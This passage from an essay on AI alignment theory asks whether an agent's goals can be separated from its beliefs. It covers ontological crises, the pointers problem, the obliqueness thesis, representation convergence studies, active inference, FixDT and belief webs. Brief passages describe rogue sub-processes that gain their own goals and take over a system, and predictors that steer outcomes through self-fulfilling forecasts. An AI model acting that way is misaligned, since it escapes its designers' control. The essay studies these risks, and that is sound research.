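Jessica Taylor has a broader objection. Translation would be easy if each new ontology agreed with the old one and only added detail, but changes in physics haven't been like that, so any match involves some distortion. Finding the translation with the least distortion requires deciding how to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks this decision is more like a preference than something rationality can settle.

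Some goals should survive such changes better than others. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept in one ontology must have a counterpart in another. Roughly, the concept has to account for everything that several parts of the world have in common, and one must be able to work it out from any of those parts alone. The temperature of a gas is a good candidate, because two distant corners of a box of gas have little else in common and a thermometer in either corner will measure it. De Blanc's agent might therefore keep its goal through the change to quantum physics if the goal refers to temperature rather than to moving atoms. The robot's concept of "alive" seems to fail the conditions in the very case where the robot needs it. A pulse is usually good evidence that a patient can wake up, but not when the patient is in a permanent coma.

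### Wanting things that exist only in a model

A similar difficulty arises when an AI tries to give a person what she wants. In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that learns people's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. People will rank a world low for containing a genocide only if the pictures show it. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

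An AI should aim at what people care about, not at their impression of it, but it's unclear what the AI should do when the thing they care about doesn't exist. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy, and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are.

Wentworth argues that the inputs to a person's utility function are mostly latent variables, things that her model of the world contains but that she doesn't directly observe. Trees, atoms and other people's feelings are all latent. An AI that uses her model of the world will make her mistakes, but if it uses its own, more accurate model, the things she cares about may not be in it. The pointers problem is to define what it means for something in the world to correspond to a variable in her model, and to find out what, if anything, does. Watching her behaviour is not enough to solve it. For example, an AI can't learn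 from her choices how much she values the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

Wentworth thinks some of these variables do have counterparts. For example, you can learn something about other trees by examining one, so an alien with very different concepts could recognise the pattern and work out what people mean by "tree".

One reviewer of the post replied that people learn, so it is better to think of them as having a prior over many models of the world than as having one fixed model. The reviewer proposed starting with a loose model that contains the things a person cares about and leaves most other details open. Every hypothesis in the person's prior must come with a map from its own states to the states of the loose model. This lets the person's utility function apply whichever hypothesis turns out to be true, even if the function depends on things that nobody observes.

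This is a good answer to how a goal can refer to unobserved things, but it handles the coma only because the map already specifies whether $x_2$ counts as alive. The robot no longer has to decide this after it learns medicine, because whoever wrote its prior had to decide it beforehand. The component that was supposed to contain only beliefs therefore now contains part of the goal.

Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, doubts there is a general way to match one model with another. He thinks the right way to handle a faulty concept depends on the preferences of the person who has it. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide to honour the wishes of the dead instead, or lose interest.

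### The obliqueness thesis

In 2024 Taylor argued against the strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve it. The problem of changing concepts was one of her several arguments. She rejects the picture in which beliefs are "diagonal", meaning that they converge on one point as an agent becomes more intelligent, and values are "orthogonal", meaning that they have basically nothing to do with intelligence. Her obliqueness thesis is that agents don't divide neatly into these two parts, but have components that change with intelligence without all converging on one point.

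Her argument from ontology is that goals depend on concepts, and more intelligent agents tend to have more realistic concepts, so goals and intelligence are correlated. For example, paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence, but they may look like an arbitrary category to an agent that thinks in terms of fundamental physics.

Ngo's essay *Value systematization* supports the first half of this. He argues that how simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent uses to predict the world, and notes that it would be odd to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. But he gives a reason to doubt the second half. He argues that even a superintelligence will have concepts at many scales, as people do, so "human flourishing" may still be fairly simple for it to express. Ngo's point seems stronger than Taylor's here, since physicists still recognise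 paperclips. Ngo also expects agents to resist large changes in their values, although they have some tendency to replace a collection of values with a simpler one that covers them.

Taylor argues that values tend to become more coherent as intelligence increases. Keeping coherent probabilities and utilities for a complex world takes far too much computation for an agent of low intelligence. A very intelligent agent will be under pressure to have them, because others can exploit circular preferences by charging for every swap. This is probably true, but coherence is a weak constraint on values, since an agent can be just as coherent whether it values paperclips or stamps.

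The other argument uses logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of programs bet on the statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and their probabilities can end up almost anywhere, so these beliefs are not diagonal. They are not orthogonal either, because the market keeps adjusting them to fit its other probabilities. Taylor suggests adding a symbol for utility to the mathematical language. The algorithm would then keep revising its judgments about each outcome's utility as it ran.

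A commenter replied that the strong orthogonality thesis already makes an exception for goals that are hard to compute. A goal is hard to compute if the best way to reach it depends on a statement that nobody can settle. This reply works for a goal with a fixed definition and uncertain consequences. It is less convincing when further thought changes what the goal is, as Taylor thinks happens to the utility symbol.

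Taylor also points out that different combinations of probabilities and utilities can produce the same choices. She argues that if complexity can be moved from beliefs into values, and intelligence affects beliefs, then intelligence probably affects values too. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it is weak when applied to a machine that stores its beliefs and goals separately.

Thinking can also change what people value without teaching them new facts about the world. Someone may feel that her identity depends on having the same atoms, then drop that belief when she considers that atoms of one kind are interchangeable. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to notice more symmetries of this kind and adjust their values to fit. She finds it hard to see such a change as applying evidence to a constant goal. A defender of the split between beliefs and goals would say that the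 person always wanted to survive and had a false belief about what survival requires. The same disagreement arises over whether the robot's "alive" had a more precise meaning all along.

Taylor also doubts that human brains have a separate component for values. A part that looks like one may store learned estimates that already reflect experience, and people form many of their values through language, which responds to facts and arguments. She accepts that superintelligences could be different, but points out that theorists have long found the same flaw in proposed AI designs with separate parts for beliefs and goals. With enough computing power, a search inside the system could produce a sub-process that has its own goals and takes over. This is a warning about the obvious ways of separating beliefs from goals, and it does not show that every way will fail.

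In the discussion, one commenter argued that the weak orthogonality thesis still holds: for any coherent utility function over an accurate ontology, an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that utility function should be possible. The commenter was also confident that designers could find a defence against rogue sub-processes. This seems right, and Taylor thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser could exist. But the argument assumes a goal already expressed in accurate concepts, whereas people who want to give an AI a goal can only express it in their own concepts, which may be inaccurate.

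Another commenter objected that goals needn't be tractable, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor answered that an agent must at least be able to understand a goal to have it. Animals that can't do mathematics, for example, don't value mathematical beauty.

Wei Dai asked what difference the thesis makes in practice. If superintelligences can still end up with different values, making sure they have the right ones seems as important as ever. Taylor disagreed, because she thinks people have less influence than that suggests and whatever they pass on will be changed in translation. She thinks it is impossible to align a superintelligence with the values people have now. Wei Dai replied that the lack of a satisfactory method of translation is very weak evidence that none exists. His argument is stronger, since few people have worked on the problem and *Natural Latents* describes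 at least some cases where translation works.

Nobody knows how far values depend on intelligence. Taylor guesses that the angle between the two is 3 degrees, which is almost diagonal, while a commenter guessed 60 degrees. Taylor admits that it is unclear what her number measures.

### Values in the way a person divides up options

An agent's concepts may contain values even if it never has an ontological crisis. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz imagines a woman, Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer sees any reason to separate meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. She also still thinks of days as ending at sunset. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten a different lunch. Aronowitz argues that Masha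 still partly values her old way of life, because its values remain in how she divides up her options.

Aronowitz makes the idea precise with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. To set up such a system, someone has to divide the world into states and the system's behaviour into actions. Aronowitz calls this division the state space. A common method called Q-learning keeps a score $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and updates it after each step:

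$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ controls how fast the system learns, and $\gamma$ controls how much weight it gives to later rewards. The reward is just a number that arrives at a certain time, and the state space determines which states and actions it is attributed to. If the states and actions don't distinguish spicy food from mild, no amount of reward will teach the system to choose spicy food. The probabilities of moving from one state to another are defined over the same states and actions, so the state space limits both what the system can predict and what it can learn to prefer.

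Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option that is best for birds. He is buying windows, and he knows that birds are much less likely to fly into glass with a visible coating. Suppose a shop stocks equal numbers of four kinds of window, which cause the following numbers of bird deaths a year (the numbers are invented).

| | No coating | Visible coating |
|---|---|---|
| Single pane | 10 | 2 |
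| Double pane | 8 | 2 |

If Hamza asks himself "single or double?", he compares an average of 6 bird deaths a year for single-pane windows with 5 for double-pane, so he orders double-pane windows and takes whichever ones the shop sends. If he asks "coated or not?", he compares 2 deaths for coated windows with 9 for uncoated, so he orders coated ones. He knows the same facts and cares about birds in both cases, but the first question leads to an average of three more deaths a year.

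It is natural to say that Hamza's values are fine and he has merely framed the problem badly. Aronowitz accepts this kind of answer for some machines. Suppose an engineer builds one robot to trim the hedges in a maze, another to find the way out and a third to clear the paths. For each robot she could choose the state space $c$ with the highest value of

$$VOR(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan the robot can make with that state space, $U$ is the plan's expected utility and $C$ is the cost of the computation. The trimming robot needs to represent the height of the hedges, while the one looking for the exit can manage with a floor plan. An observer who saw only the state spaces could guess which robot had which job. But these state spaces merely reflect goals that the engineer had already chosen.

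Human state spaces also have other sources. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Such habits persist in memory, and revising them whenever one's values changed would take a lot of effort. Because current goals don't fully determine how people divide up possibilities, Aronowitz concludes that the divisions are themselves part of what people value. If Hamza keeps ignoring distinctions that matter to birds, she would call him ambivalent about birds. He could become consistent by changing how he divides up his options or by caring less about birds.

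The evidence shows only that people's divisions have causes other than their current goals, and a habit that comes from French grammar is not obviously a value. Aronowitz also says she knows of no experiment on whether people's abandoned values survive in their state spaces, as she supposes Masha's do.

She also says that her argument does not apply to ideal agents. In Jeffrey's theory, dividing the options differently never changes how desirable an act is. Only an agent with limited computing power has to leave distinctions out. Every AI system we can build has limited computing power, so her argument could apply to one that learned its categories from human writing and then received a goal those categories didn't suit.

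### Whether capable learners share their concepts

These arguments would be much weaker if capable learners ended up with the same concepts whatever their goals. An AI could then find the things people care about in its own model of the world, and nobody could guess an agent's goals from its concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A neural network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that networks learn surprisingly similar representations even when their designs, data and training objectives differ, and that the similarity increases as they get better at their tasks.

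Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of that similarity comes from how researchers measured it. Many measures compare the overall geometry of two sets of representations, and they give a positive score even to unrelated networks. This chance score grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the length of the list of numbers representing each input and $n$ is the number of inputs, so larger networks look more alike. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is more likely to be high by chance when there are more layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, pairing, for example, one network's representation of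 a dog with the other's representation of a bridge, and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffling produced.

After this correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. The networks still had similar sets of nearest neighbours, so if wolves are among the closest things to dogs in one network, they tend to be in another. By chance, two networks would share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, regardless of the networks' size. But the distances between neighbours did not match across networks.

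The lack of agreement on distances may matter for translating goals. A person and an AI could both represent a permanent coma as close to life and close to death. Translating "alive" by similarity would require knowing which of the two the coma is closer to, and the networks may differ on this.

Studies of language models also suggest that convergence is partial. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models. On one measure, the three with the same basic architecture were more like one another than like the fourth. Three of the four reliably grouped concepts that come up in the same contexts, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. The models may therefore agree because they learned from similar text in which the same words occur together, which is a weaker form of agreement than agreeing about what the world contains.

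*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they represent their inputs similarly but reason differently. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612, so much of the similarity seems to come from the architecture. The chance level of this similarity measure rises with the size of the network, so the exact difference may not mean much.

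According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), even a close match in structure would not prove that two networks have the same concepts. Two networks might both group pictures of cows together because cows usually stand on grass. The paper recommends looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement separately trained models reliably reach. They studied dozens of trained vision and language models and thousands of runs of simpler theoretical models.

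A training objective for representing pictures or text differs from a goal in the world, such as making paperclips. To test whether goals affect concepts, researchers would need to compare systems that act and have different goals. The studies of pictures and text, including *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, don't do this. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that convergence in models that predict the effects of actions had remained largely unexplored.

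*Natural Latents* gives a theoretical reason to expect some agreement. Systems that can store or send only limited information, and must predict one part of the world from another, will often end up using the same intermediate variables. But this applies only to what both systems need to predict. The birdwatcher and the builder may have the same concept of a roof, but the builder may have no concept that distinguishes a swift's nest from a swallow's.

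## The view that goals are a kind of belief

Taylor and Ngo argue that an agent's goals depend on its beliefs, because an agent can want only what it has concepts for. On a more radical view, goals are themselves a kind of belief. The best-known version is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's goals are predictions that it acts to make true. A thirsty person, for example, predicts that she will soon be drinking and reaches for a glass to make that happen. If goals are beliefs, changing an agent's goals always changes some of its beliefs.

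### Acting to make a prediction true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston based active inference on his free energy principle, according to which any living thing behaves as if it had a predictive model of its surroundings and acted to improve the model's fit. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, explain how this is supposed to work in the brain before they criticise it. Higher areas of the brain predict the activity of lower areas, which send back the prediction error, the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The brain can reduce this error by revising the prediction to fit the senses, which is perception, or by moving the body until the senses fit the prediction, which is action.

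Suppose a woman's hand is resting on a table, 30 cm from a mug. To pick it up, her brain predicts that her hand is already at the mug, which conflicts with the signals from her arm. As long as her brain keeps this prediction, reflexes move the arm until the signals match the prediction. If her brain revised it instead, the hand would stay where it was.

Whether the brain keeps a prediction depends on precision, the weight it gives to the prediction compared with the evidence. In the simplest case, the revised estimate is a weighted average:

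$$\text{new estimate} = \frac{w_p \times \text{predicted value} + w_s \times \text{sensed value}}{w_p + w_s}$$

On this theory, a goal is a prediction with so much weight that evidence barely changes it. For example, an agent might predict that its hand is 30 cm from where it senses the hand resting. If the prediction and the evidence have equal weight, the new estimate is 15 cm from the resting position. If the prediction has 99 times the weight, the new estimate is 29.7 cm, so the prediction has hardly changed and the arm has to move to match it. Similarly, on this theory, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will not be hungry, and therefore that it will press.

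The theory is attractive because it explains perception and action with one kind of mental state and one process. Yon and colleagues quote a 2020 paper that Friston co-wrote: "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

### Whether predictions can replace desires

An agent that only minimised prediction error could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there, because it would predict darkness and always be right. Supporters of active inference usually reply that people also have built-in predictions that they will be fed, be warm and learn new things, and that these predictions would soon prove wrong in a dark room. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call such predictions optimistic priors.

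Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that this dark room problem is serious, and that the proposed solutions either do not fit the evidence or require too much computation. Klein allows that the free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false.

In 2020 he added an argument about learning, which Junker and colleagues summarise. Suppose a woman's prediction that she drinks water when thirsty is what makes her drink. The prediction has to survive evidence against it, such as a long afternoon without a drink, or she would stop expecting to drink. But if she learns that her tap water is contaminated, the prediction has to change at once. She could have a built-in exception for contaminated water, but she would need others for every situation she might meet. If she had separate desires, she could let the evidence change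 her beliefs and stop wanting tap water.

This argument works best against theories that fix a prediction about a particular act. A supporter could instead fix only the agent's prediction that she will be healthy and no longer thirsty, and let her prediction about tap water follow from that. The man who wanted gin gave up his glass of petrol in the same way. But the agent would still need some way to weigh thirst against the risk of illness, which desires normally provide.

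Yon and colleagues object that one mental state can't be both a belief and a desire at the same time. While the woman reaches for the mug, the same state can't represent both that her hand is by her side and that she wants it on the mug. According to the theory, the brain avoids this conflict by giving less weight to signals from the arm until the movement is over. But people can correct a reach if something disturbs it partway, so they must be keeping track of where the hand is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they deny that this is true of every level.

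They also point to addiction, in which people can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. Studies suggest that separate mechanisms produce the expectation and the compulsion. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder also feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

The philosopher Andy Clark replies that a desire is a prediction of what one would observe if one acted a certain way, and that its power to motivate comes from its precision. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024) discusses a related reply, on which the brain prioritizes some predictions and these function as desires.

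These replies explain how a prediction could move someone to act, but not why one prediction gets more weight than another. If the weight depends only on how reliable the prediction has been, a lifelong smoker who wants to quit should find it very hard to predict that she will quit. If it depends on how good the predicted outcome would be for her, something in her brain keeps track of value, and the theory still includes desires under another name.

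### Expected free energy

According to Junker and colleagues, both sides of this dispute overlook the fact that there are now two theories. In the older one, optimistic priors drive action directly. In the newer one, which dates from 2015, an agent compares possible plans by a quantity called expected free energy. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, describe such an agent as having a prediction model, which contains what it expects to happen if it acts in a certain way, and a preference model, which contains what it would like to happen. For an act $a$ that leads to a state $s$ and an observation $o$, the expected free energy is

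$$G(a) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[P(s \mid a)\,\|\,P^*(s)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P(s \mid a)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

and the agent chooses the act for which this is lowest. Here $P$ is what the agent predicts and $P^*$ is what it prefers. Risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, the same measure of mismatch that de Blanc used to compare ontologies. Ambiguity is high when the agent expects to end up in states where it could observe many different things. A person who has lost her keys at night may begin by looking under a streetlight because there she will at least be able to see whether they are there. In this way the formula gives the agent a reason to explore.

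The link with expected utility is that we can treat the logarithm of a preferred probability as a utility. If an agent has a utility function $U$, we can set

$$P^*(s) = \frac{e^{U(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{U(s')}}$$

and the risk of an act is then

$$\text{risk}(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{P(s \mid a)}[U(s)] - H[P(s \mid a)] + \text{constant}$$

So an agent that minimises risk is maximising expected utility plus an extra term $H$, the entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is.

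The extra term can lead to strange choices. Suppose a good outcome has a preferred probability of 0.8 and a bad outcome has one of 0.2, and the agent can always see which one it got, so ambiguity is zero.

| Chance of the good outcome | Expected utility (log of preferred probability) | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
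| 0% | −1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |

An agent that maximises expected utility takes the certain good outcome, as would anyone who simply wanted that outcome. An agent that minimises risk instead prefers an 80% chance of it, because that matches the preferred distribution exactly, and is indifferent between certainty and a 50% chance.

A designer can reduce the problem by multiplying the utilities before turning them into probabilities. Multiplying them by five raises the preferred odds from 4:1 to 1,024:1, so the agent aims for the good outcome 99.9% of the time. In expected utility theory, the same multiplication would not change any choice.

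### Does active inference contain expected utility theory?

Some supporters of active inference, including Da Costa and colleagues, claim that it subsumes expected utility theory. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) tests this claim on several examples.

Two of them use a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a punishment in the other. The agent has two moves and can use the first to look at a cue that shows where the reward is. An earlier comparison concluded that an expected utility maximiser would ignore the cue because it places no value on information. Kuhn replies that the maximiser will look at the cue if it compares whole plans. If it can't leave an arm once it has entered, guessing has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$, and looking first has an expected utility of 1.

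In another version, the agent can leave the wrong arm and correct its mistake. Guessing then gives a total reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability, and looking first gives 1 for certain. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between them. But if the agent's utility is the square root of the reward, guessing has an expected utility of 0.71 and looking first has a utility of 1. The standard economic assumption that people dislike risk is therefore enough to make the agent look at the cue.

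Kuhn gives the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. She has a 60% chance of climbing the lower one, which is 1 km high, and a 40% chance of climbing the higher one, which is 1.5 km high. If she fails, she ends up in a chasm at height zero. The average height is 0.6 km for both choices, and the outcomes are equally uncertain, so an active inference agent whose preferences come directly from the heights is indifferent. If her utility is the square root of the height, her expected utility is 0.60 for the lower mountain and 0.49 for the higher one, so she chooses the lower one.

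An active inference agent could make the same choice if we built its preferred distribution from her utilities instead of the heights. So the example is more an objection to basing the preferences on heights than to the formula. Kuhn doubts that such personal utilities fit the theory's foundations in physics, but leaves the question open.

Kuhn also finds that active inference more closely matches a version of expected utility theory in which the agent can deliberate only a limited amount. When the agent can see the state it is in, the two theories lead to the same acts if they use the same preferences. When part of the state is hidden, their formulas differ by one term. Kuhn concludes that active inference covers agents that simply maximise reward, but not expected utility theory in general. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim that active inference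 contains expected utility theory. The entropy term makes this claim hard to accept except in special cases, such as when the utilities are so large that the term hardly matters.

### Two distributions in place of one

An agent that minimises expected free energy can believe that it is in one state and prefer to be in another. Junker and colleagues conclude that such an agent has desires in Hume's sense. On their view, supporters of active inference have to choose between a simple theory without desires, which explains less, and a more complete theory that includes them.

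In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics. They say that the agent's preferences, which they call a target distribution, are not part of its model of the world, and that writing both as $P(o)$ has caused confusion. Wilson and colleagues, including Friston, now also say that active inference keeps beliefs and desires separate.

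In this version of the theory, goals have the same mathematical form as beliefs but are not beliefs. When a goal or belief doesn't match the world, it still matters whether it or the world should change, as with the lists of Anscombe's shopper and detective.

Champion and colleagues find one way the belief and target distributions can constrain each other. Suppose the world is in either a good or a bad state, and the agent's sensor identifies the state correctly 60% of the time. The agent wants the sensor to read "good" 80% of the time. If the target distribution has to use the same description of the sensor as the agent's beliefs do, no preference over states fits this goal, because the equations would require a probability of 2 for the good state and −1 for the bad one. The sensor would read "good" 60% of the time if the good state always held and 40% of the time if it never did, so the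 agent can consistently want only figures within that range. The range would widen if the agent learned that the sensor was more accurate. A designer can avoid the problem by stating preferences over states alone or over observations alone, but Champion and colleagues show that the resulting formulas are not always equivalent.

### Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

Even if goals are not beliefs, actions might be. In *FixDT* (2023), short for "fixed-point decision theory", Demski describes a decision theory for agents whose beliefs affect what happens. He credits the theory mainly to Garrabrant. His first example is the railway platform in *Harry Potter* that people can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall.

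An ordinary agent starts with a fixed set of probabilities. A FixDT agent starts with a function $b$. For any probabilities $p$ that it might adopt, $b(p)$ gives the probabilities that events would have if it did adopt them. The agent then follows two rules:

- It may adopt $p$ only if $b(p) = p$, so that its beliefs would be accurate once it held them. Such a $p$ is called a fixed point.
- If there are several fixed points, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

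At the wall, "I will get through" and "I will not get through" are both fixed points, since each is true if the traveller believes it. If she wants to catch the train, she should believe she will get through.

Some beliefs make themselves wrong, such as any probability an agent gives to the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 1/2." If the agent gives it a probability below 1/2, the sentence is true and should get a probability of 1. Otherwise it is false and should get 0. Demski avoids this problem by requiring that $b$ have no sudden jumps, which guarantees at least one fixed point. For this sentence, there is one close to 1/2.

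FixDT has no separate list of actions. For example, an engineer could connect a robot's motor to the robot's own probability that the motor will run. If the robot believes the motor will run, the motor runs, so the robot acts by choosing what to believe.

The theory links beliefs to actions but keeps the utility function separate, so it doesn't turn goals into beliefs. It does, however, make some beliefs depend on goals. Suppose two robots have the same function $b$ and the same evidence, but one's goal is to have its motor on and the other's is to have its motor off. They will have opposite beliefs about their motors, and both will be right. Changing a robot's goal therefore changes some of its beliefs, even though it has no new evidence and has made no mistake.

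Demski is pessimistic about whether such an agent could learn what it controls. Suppose the probability that a robot's arm moves equals the probability the robot assigns to that movement. The robot gives equal weight to this correct hypothesis and to a false one, on which the arm's probability of moving is half what the robot assigns. If the robot were certain that the arm would move, the two hypotheses would give probabilities of 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75, so certainty is not a fixed point. The only fixed point is 0. The robot therefore expects the arm to stay still, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the robot never finds out that it could have moved the arm.

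Demski thinks an agent can learn some fixed points but not others. Suppose the arm moves even more often than the robot expects whenever its probability is above 1/2, and even less often whenever it is below. As the robot learns from its mistakes, its probability will move towards 0 or 1, which are attractive fixed points. The fixed point at 1/2 is repulsive, because a small error there leads to a larger one. A reviewer of the post sketched how an agent could learn which of two devices it controls by using only attractive fixed points, and saw nothing wrong with ignoring the rest. Demski worries that the attractive fixed points may be terrible and that some wonderful ones may be repulsive.

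He also suggests that the hypotheses in FixDT may have a value component, because each pushes the agent towards some fixed points and away from others. In the arm example, the false hypothesis has the same effect as a dislike of moving the arm, so someone who saw only the motionless robot could not tell whether it had a false belief or preferred to keep still.

### Belief webs

In June 2026 Ngo proposed a model of agents that he calls belief webs, which, unlike FixDT, would have no separate utility function. In a belief web, each belief is roughly consistent with the beliefs close to it, but the whole set need not be consistent. As in FixDT, an action is a belief that makes itself true. For example, a person's belief that she will move her arm causes her nervous system to move it.

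On this view, a person who believes an act is a good idea won't do it unless she also expects to do it. Ngo thinks this helps to explain procrastination. It also explains why a former alcoholic might put so much effort into thinking of himself as sober. Firmly expecting not to drink helps to keep him from drinking.

To show what is wrong with treating a goal as a fixed prediction, Ngo imagines someone who may train for a race. She has a 0.36 chance of winning if she trains and a 0.04 chance if she doesn't. If $t$ is her probability of training, her probability of winning is

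$$0.36\,t + 0.04\,(1-t) = 0.04 + 0.32\,t$$

She starts with $t = 0.25$, so her chance of winning is 0.12. Suppose we represent her goal by raising her belief that she will win and holding it at the higher level.

| Belief that she will win | Probability of training needed to make it consistent |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.50 | none |

Raising the belief to 0.28 makes her more likely to train, which is what she wants. But if winning is all that matters to her, she should train for certain, and her 0.75 probability of training depends on how high we set the belief. The agent that preferred an 80% chance of a good outcome had the same problem. If we set the belief above 0.36, no amount of training can make it consistent, and she can keep it only by believing something false, such as that training gives her a 0.50 chance of winning.

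Ngo's remedy is to stop holding the belief at a fixed level. Instead, a force that he calls a drive pulls it upwards, and evidence acts as an anchor that holds her other beliefs in place. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows the idea. Let the drive have strength $d$, and let evidence pull each anchored belief back with a force equal to $k$ times the distance it has moved. Nothing anchors her belief that she will train, because any value she gives it will come true, so it rises to 1. Her belief about how much training helps settles at

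$$0.36 + \frac{d}{k}$$

If the drive is a tenth as strong as the anchor, she will train but will overestimate her chance of winning, putting it at 0.46. If the drive is a thousandth as strong, she will still train, and her estimate will be 0.361. Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which the drives become arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence, an idea he credits to a researcher known as Davidad.

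This solves both problems in the race example, but it seems to work only if every belief that isn't self-fulfilling has an anchor. If the runner has no evidence about whether the favourite will drop out, even a very weak drive could convince her that he will. Her prior would have to act as an anchor where she has no evidence, and someone would have to specify how strong that anchor is.

A critic could also say that drives are desires under another name, which seems fair for simple drives, such as the one that strengthens the belief "I will feel pleasure tomorrow". Ngo suspects that in humans these come from evolution. Higher-level goals are different. On Ngo's account, finishing a dissertation is a goal because the belief that one will finish it responds to drives acting on other beliefs, such as the belief that one won't be stressed. The goal isn't stored separately, so removing it would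 require changing either the simpler drives or the beliefs that connect them to the dissertation. Ngo concludes that goals differ from other beliefs only in degree, except in the fully rational limit, where he thinks we might be able to define a utility function from the agent's choices.

Ngo leaves several problems open. A belief web may get stuck. If training or changing her diet would each make the runner slower on its own, small adjustments will never lead her to do both, even if doing both would make her faster. FixDT avoids this by comparing all the fixed points, but finding them all is a lot of work. Ngo tentatively suggests that a belief web could explore a hypothesis without interference from its current beliefs and then gradually move towards it. He is also unsure how such an agent should reason about beliefs that refer to themselves, and what makes a belief true when its concepts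 are only more or less useful. The model will be hard to test until someone defines it precisely.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

FixDT also has a consequence for systems that have no actions apart from making predictions. Some researchers propose such predictors as a safe kind of AI, on the grounds that they have knowledge but no goals. But if people react to a forecast, more than one forecast may be accurate, and the system's choice between them affects what happens. (Text that predicts how AI systems will behave may influence language models in a similar way.)

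Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes 1, the depositors panic and the bank fails. If it publishes 0, they leave their money in the bank. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone gives the system no reason to choose the one that saves the bank. Its starting guess or some accident of its training might determine which one it settles on.

Accuracy can still favour some self-fulfilling forecasts over others. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 would also come true, with a run half the time. Its average squared error would be 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 would have no error. A system that chose its forecasts to get the best score would therefore avoid 0.5, but it would score equally well with a certain run or no run. This is a version of the dark room problem, in which the system does best by making the world easy to predict.

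Correcting forecasts to match results can make the results worse. Demski imagines a news network that reports honestly on which banks are in danger and finds that there are about 5% more bank runs than it forecasts. If it forecasts 100 runs, there are 105. If it corrects its next forecast to 105, there are about 110, because each honest correction leads to more runs.

The network's executives borrow an idea from active inference and tell their reporters to cut every forecast by 10%. When the honest estimate is 100, the network now reports 90, and about 95 runs follow, so the number of runs begins to fall. Demski points out that the published figures are no longer real probabilities. Also, if viewers notice the cut and correct for it, the number of runs will start to rise again.

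## Telling a mistaken AI system from a misaligned one

When an AI system does harm, engineers want to know whether it was wrong about the facts or had a bad goal. If a delivery drone leaves a pizza on the highway because its map is wrong, correcting the map would fix the problem. But if the drone's goal is to block traffic, a corrected map would only help it find a busier road.

### Planners and rewards

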